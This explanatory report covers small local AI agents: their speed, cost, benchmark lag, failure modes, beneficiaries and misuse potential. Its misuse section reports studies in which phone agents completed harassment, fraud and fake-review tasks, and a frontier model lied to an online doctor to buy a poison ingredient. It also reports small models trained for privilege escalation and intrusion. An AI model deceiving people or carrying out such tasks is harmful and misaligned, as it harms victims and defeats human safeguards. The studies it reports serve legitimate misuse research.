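To generate each token, a computer has to read all the weights the model uses for it. A dense model such as Qwen3.8-27B uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights are in separate groups called experts, and a small router network picks a few experts for each token. This is called sparse activation, and it makes the model faster because the computer reads fewer weights per token. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, uses 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters at a time. All the experts still have to stay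 in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Inkling 2 Mini also runs its middle 12 layers three times for each token. This adds computation without adding weights to store, but it raises the number of weights read per token to 5.4 billion. At four bits per weight, that is 2.7 GB per token, compared with 13.5 GB for the dense Qwen model. Thinking Machines assumes a memory speed of 614 GB per second in its own comparison. At that speed, Inkling could write at most about 227 tokens per second and Qwen at most about 45.

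Inkling's measured speed varies widely across the home machines in RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026). A 16 GB Radeon card generated 20.8 tokens per second with a three-bit version, and an RTX 4090 generated 59.7. An older RTX 3090 reached 152 with modified software, so the software can matter more than the card.

### What a task costs

The number of tokens in a task matters as much as the speed. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes a test in which Inkling 2 Mini used 336,715 tokens and took 41 minutes to build a small browser game and then convert it to 3D. Writing that many tokens would take about an hour and a half at the speed measured on the RTX 4090, and four and a half hours on the Radeon.

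A card drawing 450 watts for an hour and a half uses about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 12 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware costs more. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI priced a top gaming card, the RTX 5090, at under $2,500. Spread over three years, that price comes to 23 cents per task for someone who runs ten tasks a day and $16 for someone who runs one a week. People who already own a suitable computer for games or video editing pay only for the electricity.

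For occasional use, a hosted model is probably cheaper than running one at home, and its price keeps falling. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites Epoch AI research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. Small models can be hosted too, and sparse activation also lowers the cost of hosting them. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) puts that model's cost per task at about a sixth of Qwen3.8-27B's. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to run an agent at home, except for heavy users. Privacy, offline use and freedom from a provider's rules are stronger reasons.

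### How far behind the frontier are they?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Most newer estimates cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

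The most recent measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each leading open model and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extended the trend on a single index and half-seriously forecast that the lag would reach zero on that same date. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

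None of these newer figures applies to a laptop. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 GB of memory at four bits. Qwen's comparison with Opus 4.6 offers a rough check for small models. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and six months later Qwen's 27B model still scored below it on Terminal-Bench. On that test, at least, the older range of 6 to 12 months still looks about right.

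All of these estimates could be too generous, because open models compare better with closed ones on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analysis set score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measured how many months after a closed model an open model first passed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The current gap was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

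When a test's questions are public, they can enter a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting the model until its score rises. Neither is easy when the questions are secret. If open models fall further behind on secret questions, some of their score on public tests probably reflects familiarity with the test. The analysis suggests that the gap is even larger on real work, since even a private benchmark resembles the tasks developers train for.

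Other factors could explain part of the difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, which may slightly reduce the models' performance. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could make the closed models look better. All three benchmarks that test general reasoning are private, and open models may simply be weaker at it.

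Small models may gain even more from familiar tests. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers of small models were more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The DeepSWE scores are consistent with this. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77% as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but only 23% as high on DeepSWE. Its successor reached 72% of Opus 4.8's score on DeepSWE. That could mean the newer model is more broadly capable, or that Qwen had started training for that kind of test.

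A lag in months is also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for a particular job, because tasks such as filling in web forms don't get harder as the best models improve. One software developer, commenting on the WeirdML team's analysis, argued that models become useful once they reach certain levels of capability, and that an experienced programmer can already work with an open model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025.

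### Why a weak agent can compete

A cheap agent can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Li and colleagues' 4B student model solved roughly 27% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If it had a 27% chance of solving any given task on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries would be 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79%. In theory, five tries would let a model that fits on an ordinary laptop match Inkling 2 Mini's score on the same benchmark.

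The expected cost follows from a similar argument. Suppose a try costs c and the user keeps going until one works. The user always pays for the first try and, with probability 1 − p, ends up back at the start. The expected cost E therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = c / p

A small model that succeeds 27% of the time needs an average of 3.7 tries per success, while a large model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25. The small model is therefore cheaper per success if each of its tries costs less than about a third as much as one by the large model.

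But real tries are not independent. A model that misdiagnoses a bug once will probably misdiagnose it the same way again. In the extreme case, it always fixes the same 27% of issues and never fixes the rest, so five tries still solve 27%. In a milder case, it can never fix half of the issues and fixes each of the others 54% of the time. One try still solves 27% on average, but five tries solve only 49%. Any such variation between tasks makes repeated tries less useful. For a task the model can never do, the cost per success grows without limit as tries are added.

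The formulas also leave out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks check with hidden tests, which users usually don't have. Li and colleagues' trained student nearly always submitted a patch, but the patch was usually wrong. Someone who ran it five times would typically have five patches and no easy way to tell which, if any, worked.

Checking attempts can easily cost more than running them. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per attempt and a large one $2, with the success rates above. Without checking, each success costs 37 cents with the small model and $2.50 with the large one. If a programmer also spends $10 worth of time reviewing each attempt, those costs rise to $37 and $15, making the large model much cheaper per success.

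Repetition therefore helps most where success is obvious and failed attempts do no harm. A project with thorough tests can reject bad patches automatically. The fraudster with two thousand invented claims can check results even more easily, because the website shows which submissions went through. Repetition is much less useful for redesigning a payment system, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

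### How small agents fail

Some small agents repeat themselves until they run out of turns, as Ahmad and colleagues' student model sometimes did. The newest models still do this, but less severely. Qwen recommends a setting that discourages "endless repetition", but warns that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Caveman, which offers its own retrained version of Inkling 2 Mini, says the original tends to recheck answers it already has and return to dead ends. It also notes that Inkling used 74% more tokens than average in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis.

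Further training can fix much of this. Caveman released its version on 30 November, ten days after the original, and reports 43% fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy at the highest effort setting. The new version finished the browser-game task in less than half the time, but at the low effort setting it kept only 95.6% of the original's accuracy.

Qwen warns that setting a model to think less on tasks with many turns can lead to poor analysis, more failures and repeated retries, which may take longer overall. Qwen's published scores also depend on long thinking. One user complained on Qwen's discussion page that the model now thinks at its highest setting by default, and that the benchmark tables leave out the time and tokens this takes. Another replied that Opus 4.6 had also run at maximum effort. Both points are fair, but the time matters more to someone with one graphics card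 than to a company with a data centre.

A long task fills the agent's context window with file contents, test results and the agent's own notes. When the window is full, the scaffold has to delete or summarise something, and the agent may lose the record of what it has already tried. A home setup with a 24 GB card has room for only 64K tokens, so this happens sooner than in the published tests. Long exchanges are difficult even with enough memory. KIberblick reports that Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling 2 Mini is weaker than Qwen3.8-27B in conversations with many turns and on instructions with many conditions.

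Reliability also drops as tasks get longer, even for models much too large for a home computer. Another comment on the WeirdML team's analysis cites a test of Kimi K2, a large open model, by the non-profit evaluator METR. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes, and reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

Some agents use up all their turns searching and reading without ever changing a file. Before training, Li and colleagues' 4B model often submitted nothing, which is easy to notice. The wrong fixes it submitted after training take longer to catch.

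Small models tend to store fewer facts than large ones, because the number of facts a model can store depends mostly on its total number of parameters. Running layers repeatedly does not help, and Thinking Machines found that Inkling 2 Mini has about as much factual knowledge as other models of its size. The company compensates by letting the model search the web, which works well in its tests. However, an agent that searches is no longer offline, and the search engine and the websites it visits can record what it does.

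The developer who argued for useful thresholds has both Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Qwen3.6-27B, and sometimes chooses the small model. It automates much of the boring work but "forces tight supervision", so the developer still understands the code. That is acceptable for someone who can supervise the model, but a beginner who cannot read the code could not do so and would get much less out of it.

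## Who benefits when capable agents become cheap and local?

Organisations whose lawyers or regulators forbid sending code or records to an outside company have the clearest use for a local agent. Valletta Software's *Their Lawyers Banned the Cloud. The On-Prem LLM Cost 81% Less* describes an insurance group in the German-speaking countries that had a working AI pilot but could never get approval to use an outside provider. The group moved to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on two graphics cards in its own building with no outbound internet access. Valletta reports that the three-year cost fell by 81%, and that expert reviewers who didn't know which model they were reading scored its answers within 1.2 points of a frontier model's. This is a supplier's account of its own work for an unnamed client, and the reviewers judged answers, which is an easier test than finishing tasks.

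Some industrial sites keep their computers off the internet. An article from AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, explains why Goose, an open-source scaffold, was chosen for such sites, which required fully offline installation. Security teams also have reason to work locally, because their evidence is often confidential.

Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, offers a better-measured case. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares two 28-day periods of one developer's work on the company's software. In the first, the developer used Claude Opus through Anthropic's service. In the second, the developer used the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on four data-centre GPUs inside the company, so the code never left its network. But 74.9% of commits (saved sets of changes) in the second period fixed defects, compared with 45.9% in the first.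 The difference held at every level of task difficulty, though the scaffold also changed, so the model may not explain all of it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so Pegatron benefited from open weights rather than small size.

### Individuals, maintainers and researchers

The benefits for people with little money or a poor internet connection are mostly predicted. Meswani lists predictable costs and offline work among the reasons to run Qwen3.8-27B at home, but describes no users who benefited from either. People who can't afford a subscription also rarely own a 24 GB graphics card.

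In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Jain, an independent researcher in India, describes trying to pool ordinary laptops over Wi-Fi to run a model too large for any one of them. Chat worked, but coding agents were too slow to be productive. Even a small change of settings meant sending the model data between laptops again, which in one case took about five minutes for 8.7 GB. Jain later ran smaller models on single machines, but still had to deal with incompatible software and with models that described a command instead of running it. The financial barrier had fallen, but the work still required expertise and months of an engineer's time.

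Unpaid maintainers of open-source projects could give a free AI agent chores they could never pay a programmer to do. But other people's agents also create work for maintainers. In a survey of 239 reviewers reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests (proposed code changes) to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Most also described low-effort submissions from newcomers as a problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code in question. The expertise barrier used to limit the number of such proposals, so some maintainers may have been better off with it in place.

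Researchers benefit because they can study the inside of a model with public weights without needing its provider's permission. Li and colleagues could measure how far their student model drifted from its teacher only because both models' weights were public. University groups can also afford to retrain a small model many times.

People who cannot program face the expertise barrier most directly, and they have already taken up hosted agents in large numbers. Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language descriptions, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day by early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). It is less clear how much these newcomers gain. A study in *Science* found that less experienced programmers use AI the most, but experienced ones get the productivity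 gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

An agent that operates a computer could also help someone who finds menus and forms difficult, perhaps because of a disability. Qwen3.8-27B's high score on desktop tasks makes this plausible, but a benchmark doesn't show that such a person could rely on the model.

### Turning a large model into a cheap tool

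An agent can also save its user money by building something that replaces it. Suppose a shop has two million product descriptions to sort. It could send each one to a large model and pay two million times. Alternatively, an agent could study the whole collection once, then write a program or train a tiny model that does the sorting by itself. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, call this "bottling" and tested ten models on three tasks:

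- **Attribute extraction:** find a stated property, such as the material, in the text of an Amazon listing, or report that the listing doesn't give it (4.77 million items).
- **Search relevance:** decide whether a product is an exact match for a shopper's query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant (2.62 million items).
- **AI detection:** estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a document (5.62 million items).

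Each agent had one data-centre GPU, ten hours, a budget of 5 million tokens and all the items without their answers. It could choose any method, including calling its own model to label some training examples. For comparison, the researchers had the same model answer 1,000 items one at a time and projected the cost of answering the whole set that way. Claude Opus 5 gave the most striking results. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed answers.

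| Claude Opus 5 | Score, one at a time | Score, bottled | Cost, one at a time | Cost, bottled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute extraction | 0.483 | 0.461 | $27,914 | $31.40 |
| Search relevance | 0.609 | 0.499 | $17,273 | $26.28 |

On attribute extraction, the bottled tool kept about 95% of the quality at 1/889 of the cost. On search relevance, it kept 82% of the quality at 1/657 of the cost. These costs are based on token prices and exclude GPU rental. If the GPU cost $2 an hour for the full ten hours, the tool would still be about 370 times cheaper on search relevance.

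Most attempts went much worse. In 48 of the 60 runs, the bottled tool performed clearly worse than its own model did when answering one item at a time. In 31 runs, it did worse than the better of two tiny models that the researchers had trained with a fixed script on several thousand examples labelled by a cheap model. Eight runs used up their token budget and delivered nothing. In another, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was shown the first 49 lines of a file, did not act on a warning that the display was cut short, and submitted 49 answers when millions were required.

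More expensive tools were not reliably better. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 39% of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers for less than a dollar per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 6% for about $12 per run. A shop owner with no correct answers to check against would struggle to tell a good tool from a bad one.

When bottling works, the finished tool usually runs without further calls to a large model. A person therefore needs a provider's permission for only one day to get a narrow skill they can keep and run privately. At Opus 5's price per item, a $26 search-relevance tool pays for itself after about 4,000 items.

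Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper automation could displace human work. They hope that tracking progress on their benchmark will give workers, employers and policymakers time to prepare, for example through retraining. The largest employers, though, may already have reason to automate without bottling. A person who took ten seconds per item would need about 7,300 hours to judge 2.62 million search results, which would cost $109,000 at $15 an hour. The large model cost $17,273. Bottling extends the saving to firms that could not have justified spending even that smaller amount.

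### Does easier automation produce more useful software?

Two large studies from 2026 measured what happens after programmers adopt AI coding tools. The tools were mostly hosted, so the studies are only indirect evidence about small local agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. AI may not explain all of the increase. The main estimate, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was a 46% increase, and some stricter methods gave less.

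The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though reversals don't include defects that nobody has noticed yet. But the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

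Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Adopting all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. The study also found more new applications in major app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during their first three months.

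The researchers explain this by treating AI output and human effort as complements. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of code, h is human effort, and both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited code, it could rise by no more than 26%. Cheaper agents therefore add little unless they also reduce the human work.

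Jain tested small local models directly. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 15 small coding jobs when working alone, and 12 or 14 when it delegated them to a 30B Qwen model, depending on how it delegated. On a second set of tasks, which required the small model to answer in a strict format, Opus working alone succeeded in all 45 sessions, while delegation succeeded in 12 with a similar-sized Nemotron model and in none with Qwen. The format was partly responsible, since 19 of the 36 answers rejected only because the model had dropped an underscore from a name contained working code. Delegation, which was meant to save money, cost more per success than Opus working alone in both comparisons, because Opus used its own expensive tokens to write instructions and review the results. The small models were older than Qwen3.8-27B, which might do better.

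### Insecure code from honest users

A person who cannot read code can check whether an application works, but not whether a stranger can get into its database. Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They audited 200 that were live on the web and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of those. About two thirds of the 1,186 flaws were of high or critical severity. One application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information. People write insecure websites too, so the 91% isn't all due to AI, but someone who builds an application with an agent may not know that anything needs checking.

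Frontier models don't solve this problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 450 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities, using prompts that didn't mention security. The models' code worked on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the highest score for code that was both working and secure was only 25%, by Claude Fable 5. The researchers chose difficult cases where a known mistake was possible, so everyday code should be secure more often. Still, a user who tests only whether the program works would accept most of the insecure versions.

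There is only weak evidence that a model's small size widens the gap between how often its code works and how often that code is also secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared this gap in compact models and larger ones from the same family, and found no significant difference in 13 of 22 comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. However, many of the compact models are hosted, such as Gemini Flash. The study includes four models small enough to run on a home graphics card, and only one of their eight comparisons showed a significant difference. A small model can have the same gap as a larger one but produce secure code less often because less of its code works, as GLM 4.7 Flash did.

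Asking an agent to find its own mistakes helps less than a beginner might hope. In *SecProbe* (2026), no agent fully repaired more than 30% of 353 vulnerable programs, and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small, fully repaired less than 12%. Simple instructions help somewhat. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that telling an agent to follow security best practices substantially improved new server code, though agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Deng and colleagues found that better prompts and a security-focused scaffold reduced vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

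Professional teams are also checking code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate, and comments on other code had fallen to 46%.

### Are cheap hosted models enough?

For many of these users, a hosted model already removes the barriers of money and expertise. Sonthalia and colleagues list GLM 5.3 Flash at 50 cents per million output tokens. At that price, as many tokens as Inkling 2 Mini needed for its browser game would cost about 17 cents, plus a charge for rereading the history. That is little more than the cost of the electricity alone at home. Specialised hosted models can be cheaper still. One called Jev would judge all 2.62 million search results for about $105, and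 it scored slightly higher than Opus 5's bottled tool.

Pegatron's figures show how much the savings from a local agent depend on keeping the hardware busy. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading text it has recently processed. Because the agent mostly reread its own history, the hosted model cost $0.57 per million tokens, compared with $2.83 on Pegatron's own GPUs. Even so, Peng and colleagues estimate that the local system's total cost, including labour, was 40% lower than the hosted system's if other projects shared the GPUs, and 44% higher if one project reserved them.

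The insurance group could not use a hosted model at any price. A large organisation can get the same privacy by running a large open-weight model on its own servers, as Pegatron did. A clinic or small law firm can't easily do that, so it has more to gain from small models. If it has its own software, it could also specialise a model in that code, which cost about $1,300 per repository in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

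Control matters to a wider group, because a provider can change or withdraw a model that a user's work depends on. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that OpenAI's compact GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than the older GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 weakness categories they examined closely. They also found that the newest flagship in every family was more secure than the first. Someone with a local copy can keep the old version as long as they like, but they miss the improvements in later ones.

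Access to a hosted model can also stop without warning. During Jain's study, a spending limit on the Claude subscription blocked 16 sessions before the model had done any work. For most people, such an interruption is an inconvenience and a cheap hosted model remains the sensible choice, but someone who needs uninterrupted service has a reason to keep a local agent as well.

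## How much do small agents help someone who intends harm?

In tests, small models did much better at easy, repetitive work than at finding weaknesses nobody had pointed out to them and changing plans when an attempt failed. An agent needs those harder skills to break into a company's network, but posting a thousand fake reviews only requires repeating an easy job without supervision.

### Everyday abuse on real phones

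The most detailed test of everyday abuse comes from Fudan University in China. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied agents that operate a phone as a person does, by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. Their study covers 27 commercial apps, most of them Chinese, such as WeChat and Weibo. Working from six laws and regulations and 34 official sources on real violations, they wrote 144 misuse tasks in six categories:

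- **Harassment and abuse (38.1%):** insults, threats and the publication of private information.
- **False information (17.5%):** invented emergencies and other fabricated claims.
- **Unfair competition (15.8%):** fake reviews, fake traffic and mass reporting of a rival.
- **Social polarisation (11.6%):** posts meant to provoke anxiety or hostility.
- **Fraud and scams (11.5%):** investment and romance scams, or impersonation of customer service.
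- **Illegal or regulated activities (5.4%):** for example, buying controlled substances.

The study's categories follow Chinese rules and count posts that argue against marriage or show off wealth as social polarisation. Such posts are legal in most countries, so a completed task does not always mean serious harm.

Five agents attempted 50 of the tasks, chosen at random, on a physical phone. The instructions were in plain language, with no tricks to get round refusals. To prevent real harm, a person reviewed every action and blocked the final one, such as sending an abusive message.

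| Agent | Runs on a home graphics card | Completed | Refused | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | yes | 96% | 0% | 89 | electricity |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | yes | 78% | 0% | 58 | electricity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 86% | 14% | 320 | 21.5 cents |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | no | 78% | 20% | 272 | 3.8 cents |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 6% | 76% | 204 | 12.1 cents |

GUI-Owl is an 8-billion-parameter model made by training a general Qwen model further to specialize in operating apps. It completed as many tasks as Seed-2.0-Pro, a commercial model from ByteDance. In a second test, which used recorded screens from all 144 tasks, GUI-Owl scored 48.6%, while the best commercial model, Gemini, scored 39.6%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another small specialist, scored 33.3%, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

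Sun and colleagues take this to suggest that specialised small models can match or exceed commercial ones in skill. But the recorded test is a rough guide, because it counted any departure from the recorded route as a failure, even if the agent's own route would have worked. In the phone test, Gemini finished all 43 tasks it did not refuse, and Seed finished 39 of its 40. GUI-Owl refused none of its 50 tasks but failed 11, so its advantage over the commercial models seems to be mostly that it never refuses. AutoGLM-Phone also refused none, and it failed only two.

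GUI-Owl takes 58 seconds per task, or about 75 seconds per success after allowing for its failures. That is about as fast as the researchers, who needed 78 seconds per task when they did the same 50 tasks by hand, but GUI-Owl can run all day without wages. On a home graphics card like the one priced earlier, the electricity for one task would cost about a tenth of a cent. With hosted models, a thousand attempts would cost $215 for Gemini and $38 for Seed, which would be unlikely to deter anyone running a profitable fraud.

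Sun and colleagues conclude that small open-weight agents may already meet the practical conditions for automated misuse at scale. They set three conditions: an agent must have a success rate above 27% on the recorded screens, take at most four times as long as a person per task, and cost almost nothing to run. AutoGLM-Phone, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS meet all three, although UI-TARS never ran on a phone in this study. Seed scored 27.1% on the recordings but 78% on the phone, so the 27% threshold is less lenient than it sounds.

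But the study did not test the agents at scale. A task that called for bulk commenting or reporting counted as a success after two repetitions. The final action also never went through, so the apps could not delete a post, block an account or require proof that the user was human. The agents can do the work, but nobody knows how long they would last against a platform's defences.

On the recorded screens, almost every agent succeeded most often at fraud, and GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks. Many scams consist of ordinary actions, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Most agents did worst at unfair competition, because reporting a rival or placing an order to support a fake review requires navigating several menus.

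### Carrying out a task the model would call harmful

The small phone agents did not refuse harmful tasks, but they often labelled them as harmful when asked. Sun and colleagues gave several models the same 144 misuse tasks, mixed with 144 harmless ones, and asked them to judge each task instead of carrying it out. GUI-Owl labelled 68.8% of the misuse tasks as harmful and made no mistakes on the harmless ones, but it refused none of the misuse tasks when instructed to do them. Larger models also identified many more misuse tasks than they refused. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large open-weight model, identified 93.1% but refused only 2.2% at the first step, and GPT-5.4 identified 96.5% and refused 37.9%.

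To look for a cause, the researchers identified the parts of two small models that are more active on harmful questions than on harmless ones. These parts were much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge the same task. When the researchers boosted that activity, GUI-Owl refused about 65% of the tasks. The researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests before training them to operate apps, and the later training may weaken the earlier. Models may also learn to refuse harmful questions in conversation without learning to refuse harmful actions.

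The incident in the paper's title involved a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Asked to buy an ingredient for a highly toxic substance, it invented a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor, then ordered and paid for the ingredient. GPT-5.4, which had refused most of the 50 phone tasks, also completed dangerous purchases in these case studies. So someone who intends harm does not always need a local model to avoid refusals.

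### Breaking into computers

Small models do much worse at intrusion without special preparation. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test in an isolated lab, where an 8-billion-parameter model used standard security tools to attack a practice machine deliberately built with many weaknesses. A separate program scanned the machine, ranked the possible ways in and passed the list to the model. Over three runs, the agent attempted 55 tasks, each requiring it to gain access through one of the machine's services, and completed six (10.9%).

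The six successes came from the same two services in each of the three runs. For both, the scan results pointed to a single obvious action. The agent failed whenever it had to work out the next step itself. It invented commands, chose tools that did not fit the service, and mistook error messages for progress. When the controlling program reported that an approach had failed, the model often tried the same thing again in slightly different words.

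Even 10.9% may overstate what the model contributed. You et al. did not run the program without the model, and they acknowledge that a simple script working down the ranked list might have reached the same two services. Instructions for attacking this practice machine have also been online for years, so the model may have remembered them from training. They still see a danger, because an agent that works one time in ten costs almost nothing to run against thousands of machines. But every run in their results ended the same way, so running the agent more widely would find more machines with an obvious way in without getting into the others.

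Small models do better with better software around them (a scaffold), especially when they also get hints. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tests a narrower skill, which is gaining full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each solved one of 12 scenarios, where a scenario counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. With a new scaffold that made them analyse each result and gave them reference material, plus a hint about where to look, both solved eight. GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024, also solved eight with the same hints but without the new scaffold. The scaffold alone helped the small models only a little, so their main difficulty was finding the weakness. Probst and colleagues point out that ordinary scanning tools can supply similar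 hints.

Training helps even more. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for the same task, first by having it imitate a stronger open-weight model and then by reinforcement learning. They kept all details of the 12 test scenarios out of the training data and ran each scenario ten times.

| Model | Runs on a home graphics card | Success rate | Cost per success |
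|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | yes | 40.8% | 0.41 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | yes | 79.2% | 0.27 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | yes | 93.3% | 0.21 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B, no special training | yes | 80.8% | about 1.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 17.6 cents |

The trained model cost one eighty-third as much per success as Claude, and the final training runs cost about $121. This is one of the few tests that can be compared with what people could already do. On the same scenarios, earlier research found that traditional automated tools succeeded 8 to 25% of the time, and a professional tester with about five minutes per scenario succeeded about 75% of the time. The tester worked under different limits, so the model is not necessarily better than a professional, but it clearly outperformed the older tools.

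However, the skill hardly extended beyond what the model had practised. The researchers left one family of weaknesses out of the training, and the model failed eight of ten runs on the scenario that tested it, but none on the others. Gemma, which is larger and had no special training, succeeded in all ten runs of that scenario. Every test machine also had a known weakness to find, and the agent started inside the network, so the result doesn't show whether it could break in from outside.

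Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* reports a similar pattern in a simulated network. The group's 7-billion-parameter model, Hackphyr, won 94% of the simpler scenarios with no active defender, close to GPT-4's perfect score and well ahead of GPT-3.5. The model behaved erratically before training, and even afterward it sometimes repeated a safe action instead of moving on. The simulation also removed much of the difficulty that defeated the model in You and colleagues' lab, because Hackphyr used a simplified set of actions and did not have to write working commands or interpret real output.

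Together, these tests suggest that a small model can do a routine part of an intrusion reliably if someone trains it for that part. Novel intrusion is harder because the attacker cannot practise it in advance. None of the tests included Qwen3.8-27B or Inkling 2 Mini. Those models would probably improve on the result from You and colleagues, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Cheaper models that are too large for a laptop

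Much of the concern about cheap AI attackers comes from tests of mid-tier models. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, evaluated models between January and July 2026. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers the strongest models in several price categories, including GLM-5.2, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 as well as more expensive models. None of these models is small. GLM-5.2 has open weights but needs a data-centre machine, and most of the others run only on company servers.

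XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* tests agents on old versions of real open-source applications in which the company has already found vulnerabilities, and measures whether the agents can find and exploit the same ones. In most of the published comparison, the agents have no access to the source code. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a strong closed model from several months earlier, and Muse Spark came just below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Mythos remained the strongest. XBOW argues that attackers don't need the strongest model, because a cheaper one can run for longer and against more targets until it finds one real vulnerability.

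Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says this change is recent. In Johnson (2026), *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, he recalls that half a year earlier an open model on a long, complex task "would just get lost". XBOW has a commercial interest in customers taking cheap attacks seriously. It also ran the models in its own professional scaffold, so an attacker without comparable software might get much less out of them.

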